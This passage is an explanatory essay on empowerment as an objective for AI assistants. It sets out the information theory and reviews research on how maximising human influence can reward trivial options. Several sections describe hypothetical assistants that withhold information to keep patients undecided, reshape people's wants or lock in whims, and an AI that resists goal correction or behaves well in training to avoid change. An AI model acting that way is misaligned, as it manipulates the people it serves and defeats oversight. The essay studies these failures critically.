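# Empowerment as an objective for AI assistants, and how it can inflate human influence

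## What empowerment measures and why it was proposed for assistants

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot, could affect its own future. The measure comes from information theory and is expressed in bits. It is high when the agent's actions can reliably lead to many different futures, and zero when they make no difference. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents, and researchers have since proposed it as an objective for AI assistants. Such an assistant would try to increase a person's empowerment instead of working out what the person wants, and would leave the choice of goal to them.

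### States, actions and bits

A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses. An action is something the agent can do in that state. If a person is using a powered wheelchair with four buttons in a hall with four rooms leading off it, the state is the chair's location and the actions are pressing each of the buttons. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the measure covers.

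Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A random choice among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the room. A flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

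Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells an observer, on average, about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose the wheelchair works perfectly and the person presses each button equally often. Someone who did not see which button was pressed has 2 bits of uncertainty about the room, and someone who saw it has none, so the mutual information between button and room is 2 bits. Now suppose the person always goes to the kitchen. The room is certain beforehand, so seeing the button removes no uncertainty and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information can therefore change with the person's habits even when the chair stays the same.

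Information theory describes a sender, a receiver, and a channel between them that may corrupt the message. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives telephone lines, the radio link to a spacecraft and disk drives as examples. The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce, so it depends only on the channel and not on how the sender usually chooses them. For empowerment, the agent's actions are the input, the world is the channel, and the future state is the output.

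### The definition, and three cases

The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_T | s)

where A is the action, or the whole sequence of actions up to the horizon T, S_T is the state at the horizon, and p(a) is a way of choosing actions, with a probability for each. (The mutual information under the person's actual behaviour is a different quantity, effective empowerment.)

The p(a) that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, not to predict what the agent will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls it "a device for scoring the state". It typically spreads probability over many actions, which someone pursuing a goal would not do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of a cliff. An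 agent that maximises its own empowerment may move to a spot from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option, and then never jump. If its footing is unreliable, it will stay a little way back from the edge, since an accidental fall would leave it with fewer options. The agent chooses its actions by a separate calculation. For each action open to it now, it calculates the empowerment of the resulting state, averaging if several states might result, and takes the action with the highest score.

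Three small cases show how the formula behaves.

If a person has four buttons and each always leads to a different room, their empowerment is 2 bits. Uncertainty about the room is greatest, at 2 bits, when the person uses the buttons equally often, and knowing which button was pressed removes all of it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, derive the general rule that if every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Doubling that number adds one bit, whatever the new states are.

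In an example from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's paper, an agent can take a hundred different actions, but all have the same result. Its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits, because the world ends up the same whichever action it takes.

Two buttons each misfire 10% of the time, and a misfire produces the other button's result. MacKay opens his textbook with the same kind of channel, a noisy disk drive that flips one bit in ten. If the buttons are used equally often, both results are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. Knowing which button was pressed still leaves 0.47 bits, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The buttons therefore transmit the difference, 0.53 bits. LibreTexts' *Example- Symmetric Binary Channel* uses the same approach, subtracting the loss from the information at the input. The figure is lower than 0.9 bits, even though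 nine presses in ten work, because nobody who looks at the result can tell which presses went wrong. It would be 0.9 bits if a misfire left the wheelchair standing in the hall, where everyone could recognise the failure.

When actions have noisy outcomes, counting reachable states no longer works, and the standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. It starts by giving every action the same probability. It then compares each action's distribution of outcomes with the average distribution under the current probabilities, raises the probability of actions whose outcomes differ most from that average, lowers the rest, and repeats until the estimate of the capacity stops changing. This becomes impractical when there are many action sequences. An agent with five possible moves has nearly ten million sequences of ten moves, so applied work mostly relies on sampling and other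 approximations.

Empowerment can be computed over open-loop or closed-loop action sequences. In the open-loop version, the agent fixes all its actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. In the closed-loop version, each action may depend on what has happened so far, as when a person sees the wheelchair drift and steers back. Salge and colleagues note that most early work used the open-loop version because it is much simpler to compute. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop version, with a variant of mutual information that counts only influence running forward from actions to later states. The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value, since a person who is free to react may also choose not to. The two values are equal when the outcome of every action is certain, because reacting then gains nothing.

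### A motive for an agent of its own

Klyubin and colleagues wanted to spare designers of adaptive systems from writing a new utility function, a rule for which situations to prefer, for every system and every task. They looked for one that would work for any creature with senses and limbs, and did not have assistants in mind. They noticed that animals seek dominance, people seek money, and Othello players seek positions that leave them many moves. In each case, an agent that does not yet know what it will need puts itself where it could do many things. The paper sums up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

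The first experiment placed an agent on an endless grid, where it could step in any of four directions or stand still. Within five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. An immovable box blocks some paths, which lowers empowerment slightly in nearby cells, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate outcome. If the agent's sensor reports only the agent's own position, however, the pushable box makes no difference.

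The second experiment used a maze of ten by ten cells. Empowerment over ten steps ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally highest in the cells with the shortest average route to all the others. The paper adds that introducing a predator would require no special penalty for death. A dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid death without being told to.

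Empowerment is a sensible default for an agent with no task, and it identified useful places in the maze without being given the maze's purpose. The box result is less reassuring, because the cells beside the box scored highest on the grid even though the experiment gave the agent no use for a box. Whoever chooses what the state description includes therefore partly determines what the agent values.

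### Maximising somebody else's empowerment

An agent can also choose its actions to raise someone else's empowerment. Salge and Polani recount that Salge and co-authors suggested the core of this idea for robots in 2014, and that researchers later applied a similar one to computer games. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a companion for the player of a simple dungeon game. Game companions usually follow scripts, which break when the game changes, or use an explicit model of what the player is trying to do. This companion had neither. On each turn it looked two moves ahead and chose the action with the highest expected value of a weighted sum: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), its own empowerment (0.2), and the capacity of the channel from its own actions to what the player perceives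 (0.3). The last term kept it close enough to the player to be useful.

Maximising the sum made the companion recognisably helpful. It shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, kept out of the player's way, and followed the player down a narrow corridor that it would have avoided if it had counted only its own options. When enemies threatened both of them and the player was one hit from death, the companion sacrificed itself.

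The companion also misbehaved in two ways. First, it protected the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points. In most games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies, so the player's empowerment did not fall before then. The fix was to make a character's actions less reliable as its health declined. Second, the companion tended to flee from the player, because it treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, and one of them was to shoot the companion. The fix was to exclude from its calculations any player action that would probably kill it. The companion's behavior therefore depended a good deal on its assumptions about the person, even though it made none about the person's goals.

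Guckelsberger and colleagues evaluated the companion by describing what happened in scenes they had designed for the purpose, and left how players experience it to later work. A sequel, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), says the method depends on players gaining options and influence as they progress towards a goal. It argues that most games meet this condition, since players gather resources, weapons and units as they advance. It then creates opponents by reversing the objective, so that characters lower the player's empowerment.

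Salge and Polani set out the version for robots in their 2017 paper. Their starting point was the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. No robot of the time could apply such rules, because nobody could define a word like "harm" in terms of what a robot senses. Salge and Polani proposed to approximate the spirit of the laws with three channel capacities:

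- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to the robot's own sensors. Maximising it keeps the robot in working order, which corresponds to the law of self-protection.
- Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to the person's senses, while the robot does the maximising. It corresponds to the law against harm. In one simulation a laser beam that is harmless to the robot bars a person's way, and the highest-scoring position for the robot is in front of the beam.
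- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It measures the person's influence over the robot, and stands in loosely for the law of obedience.

The game companion's transfer term measured influence from assistant to player. Salge and Polani gave a good reason for measuring it from person to robot instead. When two agents share control over something, one usually gains control at the other's expense, and an assistant should have no incentive to take control from the person. In another of their simulations, the robot switches off whenever the person comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is then highest in a ring around the person, where a single step by the person can stop the robot or let it carry on.

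A person can influence the robot's surroundings directly, or the robot can notice what the person does and respond to it. Salge and Polani write that by responding, the robot amplifies the person's actions and extends their influence on the world. They add that how precisely the response matches the person's action does not matter for the calculation, as long as the response is consistent. They saw this as an advantage, because a person could learn the robot's reactions and use them as a language of gestures. It also leads to much of the later trouble, because a consistent response can score the same number of bits whether or not it suits the person.

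Salge and Polani treated the three quantities as secondary to the robot's job, not as a complete ethics. They also drew attention to the time horizon. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead may stop a bullet or a fall, but it will count a restriction that benefits the person in ten years as only a loss of freedom.

### No goal to infer

The usual way to build an assistant is to have it guess the person's goal from their behaviour and then help with it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways this can fail. The person may not act as the assistant's model of people expects, the list of possible goals may be very long, or the true goal may be missing from it. In each case the assistant can help with the wrong goal and may leave the person worse off than with no help.

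Their alternative is to add the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. They imagine a robot that controls four doors and a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal opens door B by mistake. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. The robot has helped without knowing where the person was going, and the person still does the walking. This last point matters to Du and colleagues. If a hallway is full of heavy objects, an assistant could carry the person through or clear a path, and they want it to clear the path.

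The assistant no longer needs a list of goals, but it still needs to know what the person can do, what they can perceive, and what their actions would lead to. In the example, it has to know that the person does not fit through door A. These facts are easier to observe than goals, at least in a small world, and they change less from one minute to the next.

### Keeping the power to correct an AI

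Some researchers came to empowerment through concern about control over AI systems. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let the people responsible for it correct, redirect or shut it down. The person or group a corrigible AI answers to is called its principal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats shutdown as one case of changing an AI's goal, which developers may need to do if they specified the goal wrongly. The paper explains that an AI pursuing its current goal can have an incentive to obstruct the change or to hide information that would prompt it. The AI might even behave well during training only to keep its developers from changing its goal.

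*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as a more modest target than encoding all of human morality in a machine. The system can be wrong about what is good as long as people can still correct it. Empowerment has a similar appeal, because in both cases the designer tries to preserve people's ability to get what they want without having to specify what that is.

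In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose single overriding aim is to empower the principal to guide, correct and control them. They argue that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged. If its goal is to keep the principal in control, those tendencies should work in the principal's favour, and the AI would preserve itself only as the principal's tool and stop when told. In one of their examples, an AI finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door and tells the principal, because the principal can easily reopen the door if they wanted it open, but nobody can unspoil the food.

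Potham and Harms use "empower" in its ordinary sense in that proposal, without defining it by channel capacity. But they also call for a mathematically specified reward for corrigibility, which would require a numerical measure of one party's power over another. Channel capacity is an existing candidate. Salge and Polani's human-to-robot quantity already comes close, since it falls to zero when nothing the person does can affect what the robot senses. Harms has proposed a different measure of a principal's power, which depends on whether outcomes follow the principal's values.

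An assistant that strictly maximises a person's influence in bits can fail them in several ways. It can give them a board of useless switches instead of the one door they need, because capacity counts every distinguishable outcome, whether or not the person wants it. It can make events depend on random choices and passing whims, since these carry information from actions to outcomes just as well as considered decisions do. It can magnify small actions, so that a slight hand movement has a large effect. It can scramble the controls, because swapping the effects of two buttons leaves the number of bits unchanged. It can also make the person's control depend on the assistant, so that they lose most of it if the assistant stops cooperating.

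## Derivations: channel capacity counts choices that matter to nobody

In an invented example, an assistant can arrange a hospital patient's care in one of two ways. Under the first, the patient chooses between two treatments and the room stays as it is. Under the second, the assistant chooses the treatment and the patient chooses the room's wallpaper from 1,024 patterns. Every choice takes effect without error, so the patient's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. That is log₂ 2 = 1 bit under the first arrangement and log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits under the second. An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore pick the second, which lets the patient choose the wallpaper but not the treatment.

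Even a catalogue of three patterns would give 1.58 bits, more than the choice between two treatments. This would be true even if the treatment decision were a matter of life and death, because the formula for capacity contains only probabilities. Mutual information between a choice and its outcome cannot exceed the uncertainty about the choice, so a choice between two options never gives more than 1 bit.

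If the assistant could offer both choices, it would, because 2 × 1,024 outcomes make 11 bits. The failure occurs only when it can't offer both, for example because budget or time is limited. The treatment decision then adds one bit, the same as enlarging the catalogue from 1,024 patterns to 2,048.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same reversal can occur with any number of goals and any horizon. In their environment, a person starts in a hub with N rooms leading off it. The person's goal is to enter one particular room, and the assistant does not know which. Anyone who enters a room stays there. The environment also has a board of m on–off toggles that are irrelevant to every goal. At each of T steps, the person can head for a room, flip one toggle, or wait.

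The proof compares two policies for the assistant. Under the toggle policy, the board works but every attempt to enter a room fails. Under the assistance policy, the person can enter any room but the toggles are frozen. The paper works through a case with 4 rooms, 7 toggles and 3 steps, and counts the distinguishable trajectories (whole sequences of states, not only the final states).

Under the toggle policy, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or leave the board alone at each step, which gives eight distinguishable actions. The person cannot reach any of the four rooms, so trying to enter one has the same effect as leaving the board alone. Every sequence of three actions produces a different trajectory, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, and empowerment is 9 bits.

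Under the assistance policy, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or wait throughout, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories. Empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits. The person reaches whichever room they want in one step.

The paper also reports goal revelation, the number of bits an observer learns about the person's goal from the course of events. It is 2 bits under the assistance policy, the maximum for four equally likely goals. It is zero under the toggle policy, because a person who keeps heading for one room stays in the hub, whichever room it is.

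In general, empowerment is T log₂(m + 1) under the toggle policy and log₂(NT + 1) under the assistance policy. With four rooms, the formulas give these values:

| Toggles | Steps | Toggle policy | Assistance policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 7 | 10 | 30 bits | 5.36 bits |
| 7 | 100 | 300 bits | 8.65 bits |
| 1,023 | 3 | 30 bits | 3.70 bits |

The margin grows without bound because each extra step multiplies the number of trajectories on the board by m + 1 but adds only N to the number that lead through the rooms. Extra toggles increase only the first number. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the toggle policy always wins once there are at least N + 1 toggles. Fewer are often enough. For example, with four rooms and three steps, two toggles give 27 trajectories on the board, compared with 13 through the rooms.

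The gap is smaller, but still present, under Klyubin and colleagues' original definition, which counts only the state at the horizon rather than whole trajectories. Three steps can leave the seven toggles in 64 configurations, or 6 bits, while the assistance policy allows five final locations, or 2.32 bits. On this count, extra steps stop increasing the toggle policy's empowerment once the person has time to set every toggle, but adding toggles still widens the gap without limit.

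The proposition scores each policy from the starting state only. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a deployed assistant would add up scores over all the states it passes through, which can change the result. In this environment, it would make the result worse. Once the person has entered a room under the assistance policy, nothing they do has any further effect, so their empowerment drops to zero, while a person stuck at the board still has 9 bits at every step.

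The paper also reports how often this happens in a simulation of 1,000 random one-step environments, each with 50 states to choose between, in which every possible outcome was also a possible goal. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, compared with 2% expected by chance. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation ranked at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. So if there are no trivial outcomes, empowerment is a fair guide to how much outcomes reveal a person's goals. But real environments have many trivial outcomes. In the paper's example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

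### Describing the state more coarsely

The simplest fix is to leave trivial things out of the state description. If the description includes the patient's treatment but not the walls, the wallpaper arrangement scores zero and the treatment arrangement scores 1 bit. If it includes the person's location but not the toggles, the toggle policy scores zero. Some formulations allow this, such as the one in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), where a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control, and capacity counts influence over only those parts.

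A designer has to choose some description, because the number of bits depends on it. Salge and colleagues explain that capacity can be infinite when actions and outcomes are continuous and there is no noise, since a single real number can hold unlimited information. Noise in real systems keeps capacity finite, but its value then depends on how much noise the modeller assumes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by defining "ε-empowerment", which measures outcomes only to a stated resolution ε.

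The choice of resolution is sometimes harmless. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe control of mobile agents, considers an outcome that is a single real number with normally distributed noise of standard deviation ε. Capacity is then the largest achievable entropy of the outcome minus ln(ε√(2πe)). The second term is the same in every state, so a finer resolution adds the same amount to every state's capacity, and the same state still ranks highest.

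That result does not extend to comparisons between different kinds of choice. A choice between two treatments gains nothing from finer measurement, whereas a dial that sets the colour of the wall gains a bit each time the resolution doubles. The ranking of two sets of dials can also depend on the resolution. Suppose one arrangement gives the patient a single dial with a range of 1,024 units, and another gives three dials with a range of 4 units each. Measured to the nearest unit, the single dial is worth 10 bits and the three dials 6. Measured to the nearest eighth of a unit, the single dial is worth 13 bits and the three dials 15. The finer measurement reverses the assistant's preference, although nothing in the room has changed.

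Coarser descriptions remove trivial bits, but only because somebody has decided in advance which bits are trivial. That may be acceptable for a narrow device. It is easier to know that patients care about their treatment than to know which treatment a given patient wants. Similarly, a wheelchair designer can reasonably record where the chair is and ignore the scuffs on the floor.

The repair works much less well for a general assistant. A patient who will spend three months in bed may care a lot about the walls, and if the description omits them, the assistant can take away the patient's choice about them without lowering its score. The repair also doesn't rank the choices that remain. If the description includes the treatment and a menu of 32 meals, the menu is worth 5 bits and the treatment 1. The treatment can never score above 1 bit, so the designer can put it first only by counting all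 the meals as one. The designer is then specifying what matters to people, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does this openly, by counting attainable goals instead of states.

### The long-horizon defence

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that empowerment becomes a better stand-in for people's goals the further ahead an assistant looks. Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Someone who wants to compose operas and someone who wants to cure malaria will spend next week differently, but over forty years both need to stay alive and healthy, learn a great deal, and have money and allies. Cannell claims that as the horizon grows, the best plans for almost all reasonable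 goals converge on one path, and that empowerment estimates this path directly.

In a comment under the essay, Cannell puts the claim in symbols. Let w_t be the state of the world at time t, V the person's true values, P a measure of the person's power, and γ a discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. As γ approaches 1,

the best plan for Σ γᵗ P(w_t) ≈ the best plan for Σ γᵗ V(w_t)

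for a wide class of values V. Cannell takes this from existing work on convergence and does not prove it in the essay.

If the claim holds, it resolves a standard worry about proxies. A measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people or machines optimise it (Goodhart's law). Cannell replies that empowerment is the one proxy that converges with nearly everything people might want, so optimising it harder does no damage. The alternative is a detailed model of human values, but an assistant that acted on one for centuries might lock in a mistake, because values drift and errors in the model compound, whereas people would still need options whatever they had come to value.

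The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the comments and then in a post, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). Byrnes agrees that power is useful for most goals, but objects that people want some things, such as fun, friendship and freedom from suffering, as ends. Power is worth having because people can exchange it for these things, and each exchange uses some of it up. An AI that maximises people's future power would therefore help them gather power but oppose their using it. Because the AI always looks to a later date, it would never reach a time when it favoured their using that power.

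Byrnes expects such an AI to also try to change what people want. For example, if a system of automatic contracts coordinated people better than trust does, the AI could make people more powerful by installing the contracts and removing people's capacity for friendship. Byrnes would regard that as a disaster even if everyone ended up with more options.

Cannell answers the problem of the date by suggesting that an AI could maximise people's empowerment as of a fixed year, such as 2048, and ignore how they used it afterwards. Byrnes accepts that this would remove the difficulty, but it would still give the AI a reason to discourage spending until then and to get people to give up whatever reduced their power. Cannell thinks the AI would gain little from altering people, since it would be more capable than they are and could produce the wealth itself.

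Cannell concedes that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and that an AI that maximised nothing else would always favour saving options over spending them. In a comment on another post, *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment* (2022), Cannell writes that people periodically want to "spend" some of their options, so a designer must also model short-term reward. This is why the title of Cannell's essay contains the word "almost". Cannell expects short-term wants to be much easier to learn than long-term ones. Byrnes suspects that with a good enough model of what people want, the empowerment term would be unnecessary or even harmful, because an AI that aimed at human flourishing would give people power as a means to it.

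The concession brings back the task that empowerment was meant to avoid, at least for the near future. It also assumes that the things people want for their own sake are mostly short-term, like a good meal, but many are not. A friendship can last fifty years, and people value it throughout.

### Goals that cost options

Some goals inherently reduce a person's options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) propose training assistants to increase people's influence. They say conflict with such goals is perhaps the method's main risk. Their example is a family deciding to have a child. Parents have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for families to have children.

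In a made-up example, a couple could spend next summer in any of 64 places without a baby, or any of 16 with one. While both possibilities are open, they have 64 + 16 = 80 possible outcomes, or 6.32 bits. Ruling out a baby leaves 6 bits, and having one leaves 4. The assistant therefore has an incentive to keep the couple able to have a child without ever having one. Salge and Polani's agent at the cliff likewise keeps the option of jumping but never uses it. That is sensible for a robot protecting itself, but the assistant would be applying the same strategy to someone else's life.

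Parenthood also brings many new choices, which a fuller state description would count. Whether the total then rises or falls depends on what the description includes, and the couple's wishes still do not affect it. Cannell does not dispute the general point, treating sex and reproduction as the main human drives that depart from empowerment and accepting that an AI serving a fixed set of people might seek to end reproduction. Cannell expects the problem to fade if the AI serves humanity as a whole, since children would then count too.

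Commenters on the essay gave further cases, including tourists who board a submarine and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. Both groups choose to do something and accept that they can do little else for a while. One commenter compared this to a copilot in Du and colleagues' experiments that kept a simulated spacecraft hovering when its pilot wanted to land. Another described someone who decides to die after centuries of life. Cannell answered that any well-designed AI would try to prevent suicide, and that empowerment therefore gives the right result. Many people would agree with him, so this is a weaker counterexample than the child or the tree.

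### What a longer horizon changes

The long-horizon defence does improve the hospital example. Suppose that one treatment cures the patient and the other is fatal. An assistant that looks only to the end of the week may be indifferent between them, but one that looks ten years ahead will insist on the cure, because a dead patient has no options.

The far-sighted assistant will still not give the decision back to the patient. Suppose the first treatment prolongs life and leaves 2²⁰ distinguishable futures open, while the second gives a shorter and more comfortable life with 2¹⁶. If the assistant imposes the first treatment, the patient has 20 bits. If it lets the patient choose, there are 2²⁰ + 2¹⁶ futures, or 20.09 bits. The right to choose now adds only 0.09 bits, compared with 1 bit over a short horizon. A choice between two wallpapers would add more, provided the difference was still visible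 at the end. A patient who preferred comfort would be worse off with this assistant than with one that asked which treatment they wanted.

On the toggle board, a longer horizon makes the result worse. The toggle policy leads by 5.3 bits over three steps and by more than 290 bits over a hundred. Cannell's argument depends on power being convertible. Money is useful to both the composer and the malaria researcher because each can turn it into something else. The toggles can't be converted into anything, so a person who spent a hundred steps setting them would be no closer to a room.

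Cannell could reply that the real world is rarely so sealed off. If other people could see the board, the person could spell out a message on it, and someone might come and open the door. That is a fair reason to doubt that influence is often as useless as it is here. But the help would come from whoever read the message, and the toggle policy scores 9 bits whether or not anyone is watching.

Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that comes close to a formal version of the defence, and its assumptions show where the defence stops. It concerns effective empowerment, which is measured under the person's actual behaviour:

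√E ≤ (β/e) J

Here E is effective empowerment summed over time, with later steps discounted. J is the person's average reward across the goals they might have, and β measures how reliably they choose the better action. If the horizon is long enough, high effective empowerment guarantees at least a certain average reward.

The theorem assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states in the description. Someone like that would be as likely to care about the fifth toggle as about the kitchen, and would be better off with the toggle board. The person in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' environment cares only about rooms. The theorem also assumes that every state can eventually be reached, but the person can never enter a room while the toggle policy is in force. The defence therefore does not cover the toggle-board case. Adding a learned model of short-term wants, as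 Cannell suggests, could solve the problem, but only if the model included the fact that people want to enter rooms, and the solution would then come entirely from that model.

Replacing capacity with effective empowerment corrects the ranking of the two policies, but only while the person ignores the board. A person who keeps trying to enter a room has no effect on anything under the toggle policy, so effective empowerment over the three steps is zero. Under the assistance policy it is 2 bits if the four goals are equally likely. If the person gives up on the rooms and starts pressing toggles at random, effective empowerment under the toggle policy can rise to the full 9 bits.

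## Derivations: random choices, whims and magnified actions

Capacity includes options a person would never find or use. In a thought experiment from an online discussion of AI safety, an AI gives someone a control panel for the universe. The panel can bring about anything, but the person is not clever enough to operate it, and most of the buttons they are likely to press make paperclips.

Suppose the panel has 1,024 unlabelled buttons. Twenty-four each do a different useful thing, and the other 1,000 all make the same paperclip. There are 25 distinguishable outcomes, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. To transmit that much, they would have to press useful buttons 96% of the time. Someone who presses at random hits a useful button 2.3% of the time, and the mutual information between their presses and the results is 0.27 bits.

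An assistant could help by removing the paperclip buttons. For the person who presses at random, this would raise mutual information from 0.27 bits to 4.58. But capacity would fall slightly, to log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits, so an assistant that maximises capacity would leave the buttons in.

### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment, which Myers and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaces the best possible behaviour with the person's actual behaviour. It is the expected value of

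Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_t is the person's action at step t, s_t is the state in which they take it, and s⁺ is a later state. The sum runs over all steps, and the discount factor γ makes later decisions count for less.

The later state s⁺ lies K steps ahead, where K is drawn at random from a geometric distribution, so the probability that K = k is (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. If γ is 0.9, there is a 10% chance that s⁺ is the next state and a 9% chance that it is the one after, and the average of K is ten steps. Raising γ increases this average, so s⁺ tends to lie further in the future.

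Myers and colleagues chose actual behaviour partly because an assistant can observe what the person does but has no samples of what a more capable person would do in the same place. The change also deals with the paperclip panel, since buttons that the person never uses to any effect add nothing to the value. The value can never exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over ways of choosing actions, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the one-step version "on-policy empowerment" and uses it as a lower estimate of capacity for the same reason.

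Adding up the influence of single actions can miss influence that several actions have together. In Belikov's example, an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and the environment then shows 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. If both choices are random and the state keeps no record of the first, neither choice alone gives any information about the result, so the sum is zero. But the two choices together determine the result, so their joint influence is 1 bit. The version of effective empowerment in Myers and colleagues' proofs avoids this problem by including past actions in the state.

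A more serious problem is that the score now depends on how the person behaves. An assistant can raise capacity only by changing the situation, but it can raise effective empowerment by changing either the situation or the person's behaviour.

### Indecision scores more than decision

Mutual information can be written starting from the action:

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty about the action, H(A | S), cannot be negative. Someone who picks one of two options 99% of the time therefore generates at most 0.08 bits, while someone who flips a coin can generate 1 bit.

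The 0.08 bits is an average of each action's distance from the average distribution of outcomes, weighted by how often the person takes that action. In the 99% case, if both options work perfectly, the rare one lies 6.64 bits from the average and the common one 0.01 bits. The weighted average is 0.08 bits, however different the two outcomes are. Myers and colleagues picture mutual information as the distance between the average distribution and the furthest distribution that any action can produce, which is correct for capacity but not for mutual information under actual behaviour.

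A hospital patient is almost sure which of two treatments they want, and would choose it 99 times in 100, but cannot decide between two desserts. If an assistant has time to act on only one of these choices, capacity gives no reason to prefer either, because it is 1 bit for each. Effective empowerment is 0.08 bits for the treatment and 1 bit for the dessert, so an assistant that maximizes it will let the patient choose the dessert.

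The assistant can also score higher by keeping the patient unsure. Suppose a leaflet comparing side effects would settle which of two treatments the patient chooses. If the assistant withholds it, the patient is equally likely to choose either treatment, and the choice counts as a full bit of influence.

How long the result lasts also matters. If a person sets a lamp on or off at random at every step and γ is 0.9, the later state s⁺ matches the present choice with a probability of only 55%, because later choices usually overwrite it. Each choice contributes 0.007 bits, and the discounted sum is 0.07. If the assistant makes the switch lock after the first press, that press determines every later state and contributes 1 bit by itself. The assistant increases the sum by a factor of 14 by making a passing whim permanent.

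*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy bound to train an assistant that suggests code. If a language model can predict what a programmer will type next, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant may as well type it. The method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, such as 80%, after which the programmer takes over.

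This is a sensible division of labour, and programmers can still reject a suggestion. But the bound implies only that predictable text carries little information, not that unpredictable text carries a lot. The name of a temporary variable can be hard to guess and have no effect on what the program does, while a command that deletes old files may be entirely predictable and matter a great deal. The assistant stops where it is uncertain, which is often but not always where the programmer has something important to decide.

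### Separating goals from randomness

A choice can be unpredictable for two quite different reasons. The person may know exactly what they want while the observer doesn't, or the person may be choosing at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate the two with goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal G and the trajectory ξ:

Rev = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

If the person acts the same way whatever their goal, revelation is zero. With N equally likely goals, it cannot exceed log₂ N, however many things the person can influence.

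To compare revelation with influence, they need a measure that ignores actions which merely follow events. Belikov gives a clear case. A dealer draws a random card at each turn and adds it to a stack on the table, and a robot waves left if the card is red and right if it is black. Anyone who looks through the stack afterwards can work out every wave, so twenty cards give 20 bits of mutual information, although the waving changed nothing. Directed information avoids this by asking, at each step, how much the actions so far say about the next state beyond what earlier states already said:

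I(A → ξ) = Σ I(A₁, …, A_t; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1})

The waves score zero because the next card is random whatever the robot does, but random actions with real effects still score above zero. Belikov points out that if the robot can write in a notebook, a similarly corrected objective rewards it most for filling the notebook with random symbols.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then split directed information exactly:

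I(A → ξ) = Rev + I(A → ξ | G)

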